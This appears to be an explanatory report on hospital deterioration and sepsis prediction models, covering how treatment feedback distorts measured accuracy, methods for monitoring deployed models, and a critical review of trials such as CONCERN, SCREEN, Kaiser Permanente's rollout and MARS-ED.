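In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) examined retraining with data from 130,000 patients in Boston and New York. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths in intensive care, and simulated its use in the next. They changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a set share of the patients the model had correctly flagged. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process, setting the threshold each time to catch 90% of deaths.

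With the Boston records, when only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths were prevented, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 44% to 27%. Accuracy then roughly levelled off. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published version of the study found that specificity fell by 9% to 39% of its original value after one retraining.

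The model's success in preventing deaths may not have caused all of this loss in specificity. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk died because staff neglected them. In a group of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, preventing 5% of the correctly predicted deaths changes four or five outcomes, and the neglect assumption changes about four more. The deaths from neglect occur among patients with low scores, so catching 90% of all deaths requires a much lower threshold, which flags many more survivors. The averages over all rounds fit this explanation. Preventing 5% of predicted deaths lowered the specificity from 60% to 48%, but preventing ten times as many lowered it only to 41%.

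Using one model can also distort the records used to train another. Of 1,074 deaths in the New York training data, 404 followed a kidney injury, so a system that prevents kidney injuries also prevents some deaths. When Vaid and colleagues assumed that the kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, a new model for predicting death had an AUROC of 0.83 instead of 0.86, and its specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

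Two models running together interfered with each other more directly, because acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition and makes the other prediction outdated. If staff acted on three-quarters of correct predictions, the share of predictions that were both current and correct fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. A hospital that runs separate sepsis and deterioration models should therefore recalculate both predictions after a change in treatment.

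In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a feedback loop in which acting on wrong predictions makes them come true. For example, a patient whom a model wrongly expects to die might receive only comfort care, and then die. Using 31,269 intensive care stays, they started with a model that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, recorded every wrongly flagged patient as a death, and updated the model repeatedly. The false-positive rate kept climbing while the AUROC stayed stable, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. The same could happen to a sepsis model if its false alerts prompted orders that met the definition of sepsis.

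This assumes doctors believe every wrong prediction, which is unrealistic. The rise was much smaller when they were sceptical. Still, the simulation shows why it is hard to decide whether and how to update a model. A model trained on the oldest records and never updated did much worse than one updated on clean records, but better than one updated on records the loop had corrupted. Refitting on only the latest year, which earlier research had recommended for keeping up with change, was among the worst methods once the loop was present.

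### Control charts

A control chart plots a measurement over time against limits that ordinary variation rarely crosses. For the share of patients with an alert, p, among n patients in hospital, the usual limits are

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A hospital with 400 patients and a usual share of 9% would have limits of 4.7% and 13.3%. The average across the 24 hospitals reached 15% in the week beginning on day 14, so a chart like this would have given a warning before the biggest jump in alerts. The formula is approximate because most patients are the same from one day to the next, so a hospital should check the limits against its own data from past months.

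Staff can update a chart of alert rates every day because it doesn't require data on patient outcomes. The chart shows whether the alert rate has changed, but not whether the alerts are correct. If a model began to miss septic patients and flagged an equal number of other patients instead, the alert rate would stay the same.

Charts of accuracy can detect that kind of failure, but only after outcomes are known. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a first signal, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. The delay is shorter for early-warning systems, since most predict events within hours or days.

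A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, lasting changes. It adds up how far each new result, x, exceeds its usual value, μ, after subtracting a small allowance, k:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

On a chart that keeps a running sum of a model's errors, one bad week barely moves the sum, but several slightly bad weeks push it over the limit and trigger a warning. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) applied such a chart to a calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the pandemic, the chart gave a warning for a version of the calculator that never changed, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. Retraining can therefore work when outside changes matter more than the model's own effect on the data. But Ansari and colleagues point out that in simulations this chart became less effective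 as clinicians trusted the model more.

### Withholding some alerts at random

The most direct way to learn what would happen without the alerts is to keep scoring every patient but hide the alerts for a randomly chosen group. Those patients' outcomes show the model's true accuracy, and their records are safe to use for retraining. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires current data on care without the model.

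In the earlier example, hiding the alerts for 100 flagged patients would let the hospital measure the true PPV of 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. It would also allow 20 events that staff could have prevented. Hiding alerts does more harm the better the system works, and none if the alerts have no effect. Ansari and colleagues raise the ethical problem of withholding a tool that has become part of standard care. That objection is much weaker when nobody has shown that the system helps, which is also when a hospital has the most to learn from the measurement.

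Randomising individual patients can also make care in the two groups more alike, because nurses who have seen hundreds of alerts may start to recognise the same patterns without an alert and treat the comparison patients sooner. Randomising whole wards or time periods reduces this problem but needs more patients.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

A hospital can also ask whether an alert deserved a response given what was known at the time. If a reviewer decides that the patient needed urgent assessment, the alert counts as correct even if treatment then prevented the predicted event.

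*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of this kind at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, where a model warned of worsening tetanus in 15 patients. Clinicians annotated 1,105 of 3,406 records in real time, but their judgements were not always reliable. For one patient whom the researchers examined closely, a clinician confirmed eight alerts but dismissed or doubted five others that came less than six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Clinicians may therefore mark a model's best alerts as false when it detects decline before they can.

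Reviewers who see only alerts learn nothing about the cases the system missed, so they also need a sample of unflagged patients. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that agreement between staff and the model may reflect overreliance, so it does not prove that the model is accurate.

Recording what staff did helps to interpret a fall in accuracy, because treatment can prevent the events a model predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that poor apparent accuracy could be a sign of success if staff usually follow the model's recommendations. If staff rarely follow them, treatment can explain little of the fall.

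### Correcting for treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the events that staff prevented and adding them back. If c is the change in the overall event rate that the system caused, and a is the share of patients it flags, then

$$\text{true PPV} = \text{measured PPV} - \frac{c}{a}$$

In the example, the system flags a tenth of patients and lowers the event rate by 20 per 1,000 patients, so c is −0.02. The true PPV is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%.

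A hospital can't observe c directly, so it estimates c by multiplying the number of extra treatments by the reduction in risk from each. Suppose staff treated 40 of every 1,000 patients before launch and treat 120 afterwards, and each treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points. The 80 extra treatments then prevent 20 events.

The method recovered the true accuracy in simulations, but the effect of treatment is hard to estimate from hospital records. Doctors treat the sickest patients first, so treated patients often do worse than untreated ones even when the treatment works. Adding treatment as a model input doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because the model may learn to associate a drug with danger. The method also allows only one prediction per patient or stay, whereas most early-warning systems produce dozens. Ansari and colleagues leave repeated predictions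 to future research.

### MedLog and the BEACON trial in Bern

All these methods require a record of what the model predicted, who saw the prediction and what they did, which hospitals often lack. Vaid and colleagues warn that without this record, a model's true effect may be impossible to measure. Plans for monitoring are also rare. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

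Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format for logging every use of a medical model. It is based on the logs that computer systems keep of their own events. Each record has nine fields:

- a header with the time and technical details
- the model and its version
- the user or program that ran it
- the patient or other subject
- the inputs
- internal steps, such as the importance of each input
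- the output that people saw
- the outcome
- feedback from users

Hospitals can add outcomes and feedback later, and can start with only a few of the fields.

The most relevant test was in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern. BEACON, a system trained on records from the same unit, predicts circulatory or respiratory failure and updates its scores every five minutes. Because the hospital had replaced its data system in 2024, the team had to match the new record fields to the model's inputs, check the model on recent records and run it silently before launch. MedLog then recorded 223,840 predictions for 212 admissions over 114 days.

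Doctors had complained of frequent alerts just after admission, and in the log, 16.5% of all alerts came in the first hour. These alerts were about as frequent among patients who later had organ failure (16.4 per 100 patient-hours) as among those who stayed stable (17.4), so they did not help identify the patients at greatest risk. The team stopped sending doctors alerts during the first hour, when staff are already at the bedside.

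The log also revealed a fault that bedside staff had not noticed. Among patients who would have circulatory failure within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to use a recent test as a proxy for staff concern. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for an improvement in the patient's condition. Evaluations before launch had found only a minor effect because they excluded times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing.

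Staff ran a lactate test within four hours after 74% of circulatory alerts, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods without an alert in the same patients. After adjustment for the time since the previous test, the hazard ratio was 1.84, with an uncertainty range of 1.29 to 2.62. The alerts may have prompted the extra tests, or doctors may have independently noticed the same decline that the software detected.

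If the alerts did prompt extra lactate tests, those tests could also have raised BEACON's measured accuracy. Its definition of circulatory failure requires a lactate level above 2, so a patient with low blood pressure can't count as a case until somebody measures lactate. More testing after alerts would therefore find more cases among flagged patients than among equally ill patients without an alert.

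The team also used a CUSUM chart to track the difference in AUROC between men and women. For circulatory failure, the AUROC over the whole pilot was 0.87 for men and 0.81 for women. The CUSUM value briefly exceeded its warning limit (0.231 against 0.225) and then fell back. The researchers attribute this to small numbers in some periods, which is plausible because only 64 of the patients were women. They had also set the limit using two 18-day periods, too few to establish how much the difference normally varies.

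The pilot is part of a randomised trial in which two parts of the intensive care unit alternate between periods with and without BEACON's alerts. The log covers only patients whose doctors could receive alerts. If the software also runs silently during the other periods, the researchers could compare lactate tests after visible and hidden alerts to find out how many of the extra tests the alerts caused.

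## Do these systems save lives, and do they beat simple scores?

Some of these systems probably prevent deaths, but the trial evidence is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The best machine-learning models predict deterioration better than a free points score such as NEWS, but at least one widely used model predicts it worse. None of the trials below tested whether patients do better when a model, rather than a points score, triggers the response.

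### Six scores on the same patients

In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. Three are proprietary: eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts deterioration of any kind and is separate from Epic's sepsis model. The other three are free, points-based scores: NEWS, NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The researchers picked one moment at random from each stay and checked whether the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care within the next 24 hours. They repeated this sampling 100 times.

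| Score | Free to use | AUROC | Median lead time at the high-risk threshold (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | No | 0.895 | 11 |
| NEWS2 | Yes | 0.831 | 6 |
| NEWS | Yes | 0.829 | 8 |
| Rothman Index | No | 0.828 | 0 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | No | 0.808 | 1 |
| MEWS | Yes | 0.757 | 5 |

A nurse with a paper chart could therefore have ranked these patients better than Epic's index did. At thresholds that matched the sensitivity of a NEWS total of 5, the PPV was 6.3% for Epic's index and 17.3% for eCART, or about 15 false alerts for each correct one with Epic's index and five with eCART. An event counts as zero hours of lead time if the score never reached the threshold, so the Rothman Index's median of zero means that it gave no useful warning of at least half the events at that setting.

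At the lower threshold, eCART flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations. The difference in flagged patients averages about three and a half per hospital per day over the study's four years and eight months.

Researchers with no stake in eCART need to replicate its result. Four members of the Yale team, including Edelson and Churpek, also developed eCART, and *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) lists its seller, AgileMD, among the author affiliations. Rapid response nurses at four of the seven hospitals received live alerts during the study, and any events the nurses prevented would have lowered the measured accuracy of the score behind the alerts.

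### A smaller gain in Denmark

*Complex models, marginal benefits*, a preprint covering 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023, found much smaller gains from machine learning. A gradient-boosting model using vital signs, laboratory results, demographic details and medical history predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.902 for NEWS. The researchers weighted the records to allow for treatment that staff had already given.

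The model's net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false ones, exceeded that of NEWS by at most the equivalent of predicting 1.8 more deaths per 10,000 patients with no extra false alerts. Any such gain must be small, because net benefit cannot exceed the rate of the predicted event and few patients die within a given day. An average over all patients could also hide a larger gain among the sickest.

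The same formula gives a very different answer for the Yale counts. If staff consider a 5% risk worth checking, a false flag counts 1/19 as much as a correct one. At that weighting, eCART's 41,474 avoided false flags outweigh its 66 extra misses by the equivalent of about 2,100 correct flags, or 58 per 10,000 stays.

Much of the contrast comes from what each team counted. Most of the Yale events were transfers to intensive care, which are far more common than deaths within a day, and the Yale counts cover whole stays. The Yale figure also depends on the hospital keeping the NEWS threshold at 5. Raising it would remove many false flags and narrow the gap.

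The Danish team also tested simpler scores. Removing blood pressure and temperature from NEWS lowered the AUROC to 0.879, but then adding age and sex raised it to 0.908, slightly above full NEWS. Part of a complex model's gain over NEWS may therefore come from using the patient's age.

The team estimates that the shortened score would save about three minutes per patient encounter, or 98 full-time posts a year. It would also produce up to 1.7 fewer correct identifications per 10,000 patients, almost exactly the number that machine learning adds. Anyone who considers the gain from machine learning negligible must also consider this loss negligible.

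Beating NEWS would matter less if NEWS itself did little for patients, and *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that neither systematic reviews nor randomised trials have found a clear benefit from NEWS or similar scores. To help patients, a score has to give staff new information that they can act on.

### CONCERN and the deaths it counted

The largest reported reduction in deaths comes from a randomised trial of CONCERN, which looks for the extra checks and notes that worried nurses record. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States to use CONCERN or continue as before (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). *Nature Medicine* later published the trial, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate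 to Save Lives*.

On the units with CONCERN, every nurse, doctor and other prescriber on a patient's team saw a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly, on the patient list. The icon did not interrupt anyone, and the hospitals set no new rules for responding to it. Across 60,893 stays, the adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN, with an uncertainty range of 22% to 47%. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, gives death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients.

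Those rates come from 181 deaths with CONCERN and 265 without, but the researchers counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so they excluded deaths that followed sepsis or an unexpected transfer to intensive care. This exclusion matters because these transfers were 24.9% more likely with CONCERN.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra transfers cannot explain the whole result. At the usual-care rate, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 such deaths, 133 more than it did. It had about 58 more transfers than expected for its size. Even if all 58 patients later died, more than half of the difference would remain. A better test would compare all hospital deaths in the two groups, including those after a transfer.

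The exclusions could also have favoured CONCERN. The researchers left out patients who received do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care-only orders before any of the events. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, some dying patients would have been left out of the CONCERN group, and their deaths would not have been counted.

By chance, the usual-care group also had more intensive care units than the CONCERN group (12 versus nine). The researchers adjusted for time in intensive care, but the raw death rates do not reflect that adjustment. A one-third reduction in deaths is surprisingly large for a coloured icon that requires no response, so the result needs a second trial.

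### Faster antibiotics in emergency departments

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the small randomised trial that Epic publicised in 2021. The trial tested a sepsis alert on 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland. For half of them, the alert put a flag in the record for the treating staff and notified the department's pharmacist. Those patients received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Staff did not give more antibiotics or fluids overall.

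Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days against 22.5. That measure combines survival with time in hospital, and Hospital Healthcare reports that neither hospital deaths nor length of stay differed significantly on its own. The trial also can't separate the effect of the flag from that of telling a pharmacist, who can have the drug ready before anyone asks for it.

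A trial in Thailand found a similar effect on treatment speed. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care.

### SCREEN and the effect of adjustment

The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia tested a sepsis alert that doesn't use machine learning. The software sent an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure or an altered mental state. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which covered 45 wards at five hospitals. All the wards began with the alert running silently, and groups of five wards switched to visible alerts in random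 order, about two months apart.

The alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were expected to acknowledge it and document their assessment. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive care research, reports that nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of the patients who triggered one, and doctors for 72%. Staff ordered fluids within 12 hours for 14.4% of these patients, compared with 6.8% of patients whose alert was silent.

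After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts. Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients died with visible alerts and 3.1% without. Both results can be right, because most patients with visible alerts were admitted later in the trial, during the pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of those without.

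These invented figures show how an effect can disappear from the totals.

| Period | Deaths without alerts | Deaths with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 256 of 8,000 (3.2%) | 54 of 2,000 (2.7%) |
| Second half | 84 of 2,000 (4.2%) | 286 of 8,000 (3.6%) |
| **Both** | **340 of 10,000 (3.4%)** | **340 of 10,000 (3.4%)** |

In each half, alerts lower the risk of death by about 15%, but the totals are identical because most patients with alerts arrived in the deadlier half. Adjusting for the period reveals the effect. In the real trial, however, the whole reduction depends on this adjustment being right, at a time when the pandemic was changing which patients came in and the hospitals were turning some wards into intensive care units.

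The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The published estimate of one death avoided for every 206 patients implies about 143 fewer deaths among the 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts. Only 4,299 of those patients triggered an alert. Compared with patients whose alerts were silent, roughly 330 more of them had fluids ordered within 12 hours, 370 more started new antibiotics during their stay and 170 more had a prompt lactate test. Those treatments would have to be extraordinarily effective to save 143 people. Closer monitoring that wasn't recorded might explain some of the effect.

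Some outcomes got worse when alerts were visible. Patients were more likely to need an emergency resuscitation call, start dialysis, or catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. Resistant bacteria, however, became less common.

The same problem of adjustment will arise in a planned Korean trial, because its wards will also switch over in stages. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the plan in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

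### Trials that found no benefit

In 2014 Kollef and colleagues published a randomised trial of computer-generated deterioration alerts sent to a rapid response team. Patients whose alerts reached staff left hospital sooner but were no less likely to die or need intensive care. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes the trial as rigorous but much smaller than Kaiser Permanente's study of its own system.

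The machine-learning model tested in the MARS-ED trial in Maastricht was accurate, but almost nobody acted on its estimates. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that doctors assessed 1,303 emergency patients and, for 644 of them, also saw the model's estimate of the risk of death within 31 days. The model's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for NEWS and two other standard scores, and 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' own judgements.

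The estimate changed the treatment plan for one patient out of 644. Forty-five patients died in each group. Doctors saw the estimate only after they had examined the patient and drafted a plan, and it came with no recommended action. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths, but the model could hardly have had one by changing a single plan.

### Kaiser Permanente's staged rollout

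The most persuasive evidence outside randomised trials comes from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which has 21 hospitals. Its model estimates each ward patient's risk of deterioration every hour and sends an alert when the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%. The model has an AUROC of 0.82. At the 8% threshold, it detects only 49% of deteriorations and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

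Ward staff never see the score. A specially trained nurse working remotely reviews the patient's chart and, if necessary, calls a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse examines the patient and contacts the doctor, who may start a rescue plan, arrange a transfer to intensive care or ask for palliative care. The remote nurse then follows the patient to make sure staff carry out each step.

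Kaiser switched the system on at 19 hospitals at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar's team compared patients who triggered alerts with patients whose records showed they would have triggered one before their hospital had the system. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients with the system had died, compared with 20.4% of those without it. After adjustment for illness and for trends over time, the relative risk of death was 0.84, with an uncertainty range of 0.78 to 0.90. The team estimates that the system prevented three deaths for every 1,000 ward patients.

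Deaths among patients who never reached the alert threshold barely changed (relative risk 0.97). If Kaiser's hospitals had been improving generally, these patients should have benefited too. But they also became slightly less likely to go to intensive care, though no alert had changed their treatment, so something besides the alerts was probably changing.

The team started with the three hospitals where it expected the most outcome events, such as deaths, and ordered the other 16 by practical convenience. Escobar also reports no clinically significant change in treatments or in how often staff measured vital signs, so the study cannot show how the system prevented deaths. A broad change in the hospitals' culture remains a possible explanation.

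### Patients just above and below Stanford's threshold

Stanford used the Epic Deterioration Index, the score that did worse than NEWS at Yale. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients whose scores were just below the alert threshold with patients whose scores just reached it. The threshold was 65 out of 100, according to The Hospitalist. A patient who peaks at 64 should be about as ill as one who peaks at 66, so if outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the alert is probably the cause.

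The alert went to the patient's nurse and the junior doctors. According to Stanford's guide for staff, the nurse first checked the patient with a colleague. The nurse and doctors then discussed the likely cause and agreed on a response. Among 963 patients near the threshold, the alert reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 20.1. The true effect could therefore be very small or very large, and the estimate applies only to patients close to the threshold.

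An escalation meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Counting a rapid response call as a bad outcome is questionable. If the nurse and doctors meet early and deal with the problem themselves, the number of calls will fall even if patients are no healthier. Other hospitals introduce alerts to produce more of these calls.

### How before-and-after studies mislead

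One of them, RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, sent alerts from the same Epic index directly to its rapid response teams. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After launch, the share who received a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and the share who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death were 24% lower before adjusting for how ill the patients were and 18% lower after adjusting, so the later patients were probably healthier to begin with.

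Adjustment cannot remove the effects of everything else that changed. RWJBarnabas trained its staff when it introduced the alerts, and Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* shows that the alerts went live while the health system was still moving its hospitals onto Epic's records. The researchers credit the program as a whole, and one said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

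Launching a system can also change which patients count as high-risk. Suppose 1,000 patients reach the highest-risk category in a year and 231 of them die. After launch, nurses measure vital signs more often and catch brief abnormal readings they previously missed. Another 300 patients, less ill than the rest, now enter the category, and 12 of them die. The death rate in the category falls from 23.1% to 18.7% (243 of 1,300), though no lives have been saved. There is no evidence that this happened at RWJBarnabas, but a hospital can check for it by also tracking deaths among all its patients.

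A comparison group helps separate a system's effect from changes that affect the whole hospital. In Canada, Verma and colleagues compared how outcomes changed on general medicine wards that received alerts from a system called CHARTwatch and on specialist wards that did not, over the same period. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports 13,649 admissions for the general medicine wards and 8,470 for the specialist wards. Nurses used the risk estimates to decide which patients to watch closely and which nurse should take each patient.

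Two well-known sepsis systems have been evaluated only in non-randomised studies. One is COMPOSER, a San Diego model that gives no score for patients who differ too much from those in its training data. It alerts nurses in emergency departments, and researchers compared deaths there before and after its launch. Deaths from sepsis fell, but the comparison has the weaknesses just described.

TREWS alerts clinicians to possible sepsis, and they confirm or dismiss the suspicion. In its main study, septic patients died less often when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when none did. But a doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the case is straightforward or the ward is quiet, and either would improve the patient's chances even without the software.

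A study at Mount Sinai in New York was also not randomised. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that patients whose care team received alerts were 43% more likely to have their care stepped up and significantly less likely to die.

### Why a mediocre predictor can help and a good one can fail

An alert prevents a death only if the model flags the patient, staff are not already giving the right care, somebody acts, and the treatment works. In this invented comparison, each row counts the patients from the row above who also meet the next condition.

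| | Mediocre model, strong response | Accurate model, weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Would die without the system | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 500 (50%) | 800 (80%) |
| Not already getting the right care | 200 (40%) | 80 (10%) |
| Staff act on the alert | 160 (80%) | 24 (30%) |
| Saved by treatment | 40 (25%) | 6 (25%) |

The less accurate model saves more than six times as many people. Kaiser's system resembles the first column because it misses half of all deteriorations but has nurses assigned to answer every alert. MARS-ED resembles the second column. An accurate model can easily end up in the second column because staff are often already treating the patients who are easiest to flag.

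An alert can also help when it tells staff nothing new. In interviews at Stanford, nurses and other non-physicians said they often did not feel empowered to act when the team disagreed about a patient (Stanford Medicine, *HIMSS Davies Award Case Study*, 2023). An alert that requires a conversation gives a worried nurse a reason to call the doctor. CONCERN may work in a similar way, by showing doctors a worry that was previously buried in the nurse's charting.

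If much of the benefit comes from the response, a simpler score might trigger it almost as well. SCREEN's three-item rule had an adjusted relative risk of 0.85, nearly the same as the 0.84 for Kaiser's model, which uses laboratory results, vital signs and a year of medical history. The two figures cover different patients and both are uncertain, so they don't prove that the methods are equally good, but they also provide no evidence that a more complex model saves more lives.

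### Remote nurses or bedside staff?

Duke's old NEWS alerts went to bedside nurses, who generally ignored them. Kaiser sends alerts to remote nurses and reports fewer deaths. The wider evidence is mixed on whether hospitals should keep alerts away from the bedside.

| System | First to receive the alert | Reported effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's NEWS alert | Bedside nurse | No clear change |
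| SCREEN | Patient's nurse and doctor | 15% lower risk, only after adjustment |
| CONCERN | Whole care team | 35.6% lower risk, first events only |
| Kollef's trial | Rapid response team | No change |
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | 18% lower odds |
| Kaiser | Remote nurse | 16% lower risk |

Alerts sent to rapid response teams had no effect on deaths in one randomised study and were associated with a large reduction in a non-randomised one. The table cannot show which recipient is best, because the systems also differed in their models, thresholds, staffing and training, and no study in the table randomly assigned which staff received the alerts.

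Remote nurses can read the chart and discard false alerts, so ward staff hear only about the rest. They see many such patients and have no drugs to give or calls to answer at the bedside. They also check later whether anyone followed the plan, which an automatic page cannot do. But they cannot see that a patient looks grey or has become confused, and each extra person in the chain adds delay. The delay is acceptable at Kaiser because its alerts predict 12 hours ahead and do not need an immediate response.

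Besides the remote nurses, Kaiser gave each hospital with the system a rapid response nurse who was on duty around the clock and had no regular patients. Some of the benefit may come from having an experienced nurse free to visit sick people, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of the model.

A remote nursing team works best for large groups of hospitals. If 21 hospitals had 150 ward patients each, Kaiser's alert rate would produce about 90 alerts a day, or nearly four an hour, enough to occupy a small team day and night. One hospital of that size would have about four alerts a day, far too few to justify its own remote nurses. It would have to share a team with other hospitals or give the alerts to staff with other duties, as RWJBarnabas did with its rapid response teams.
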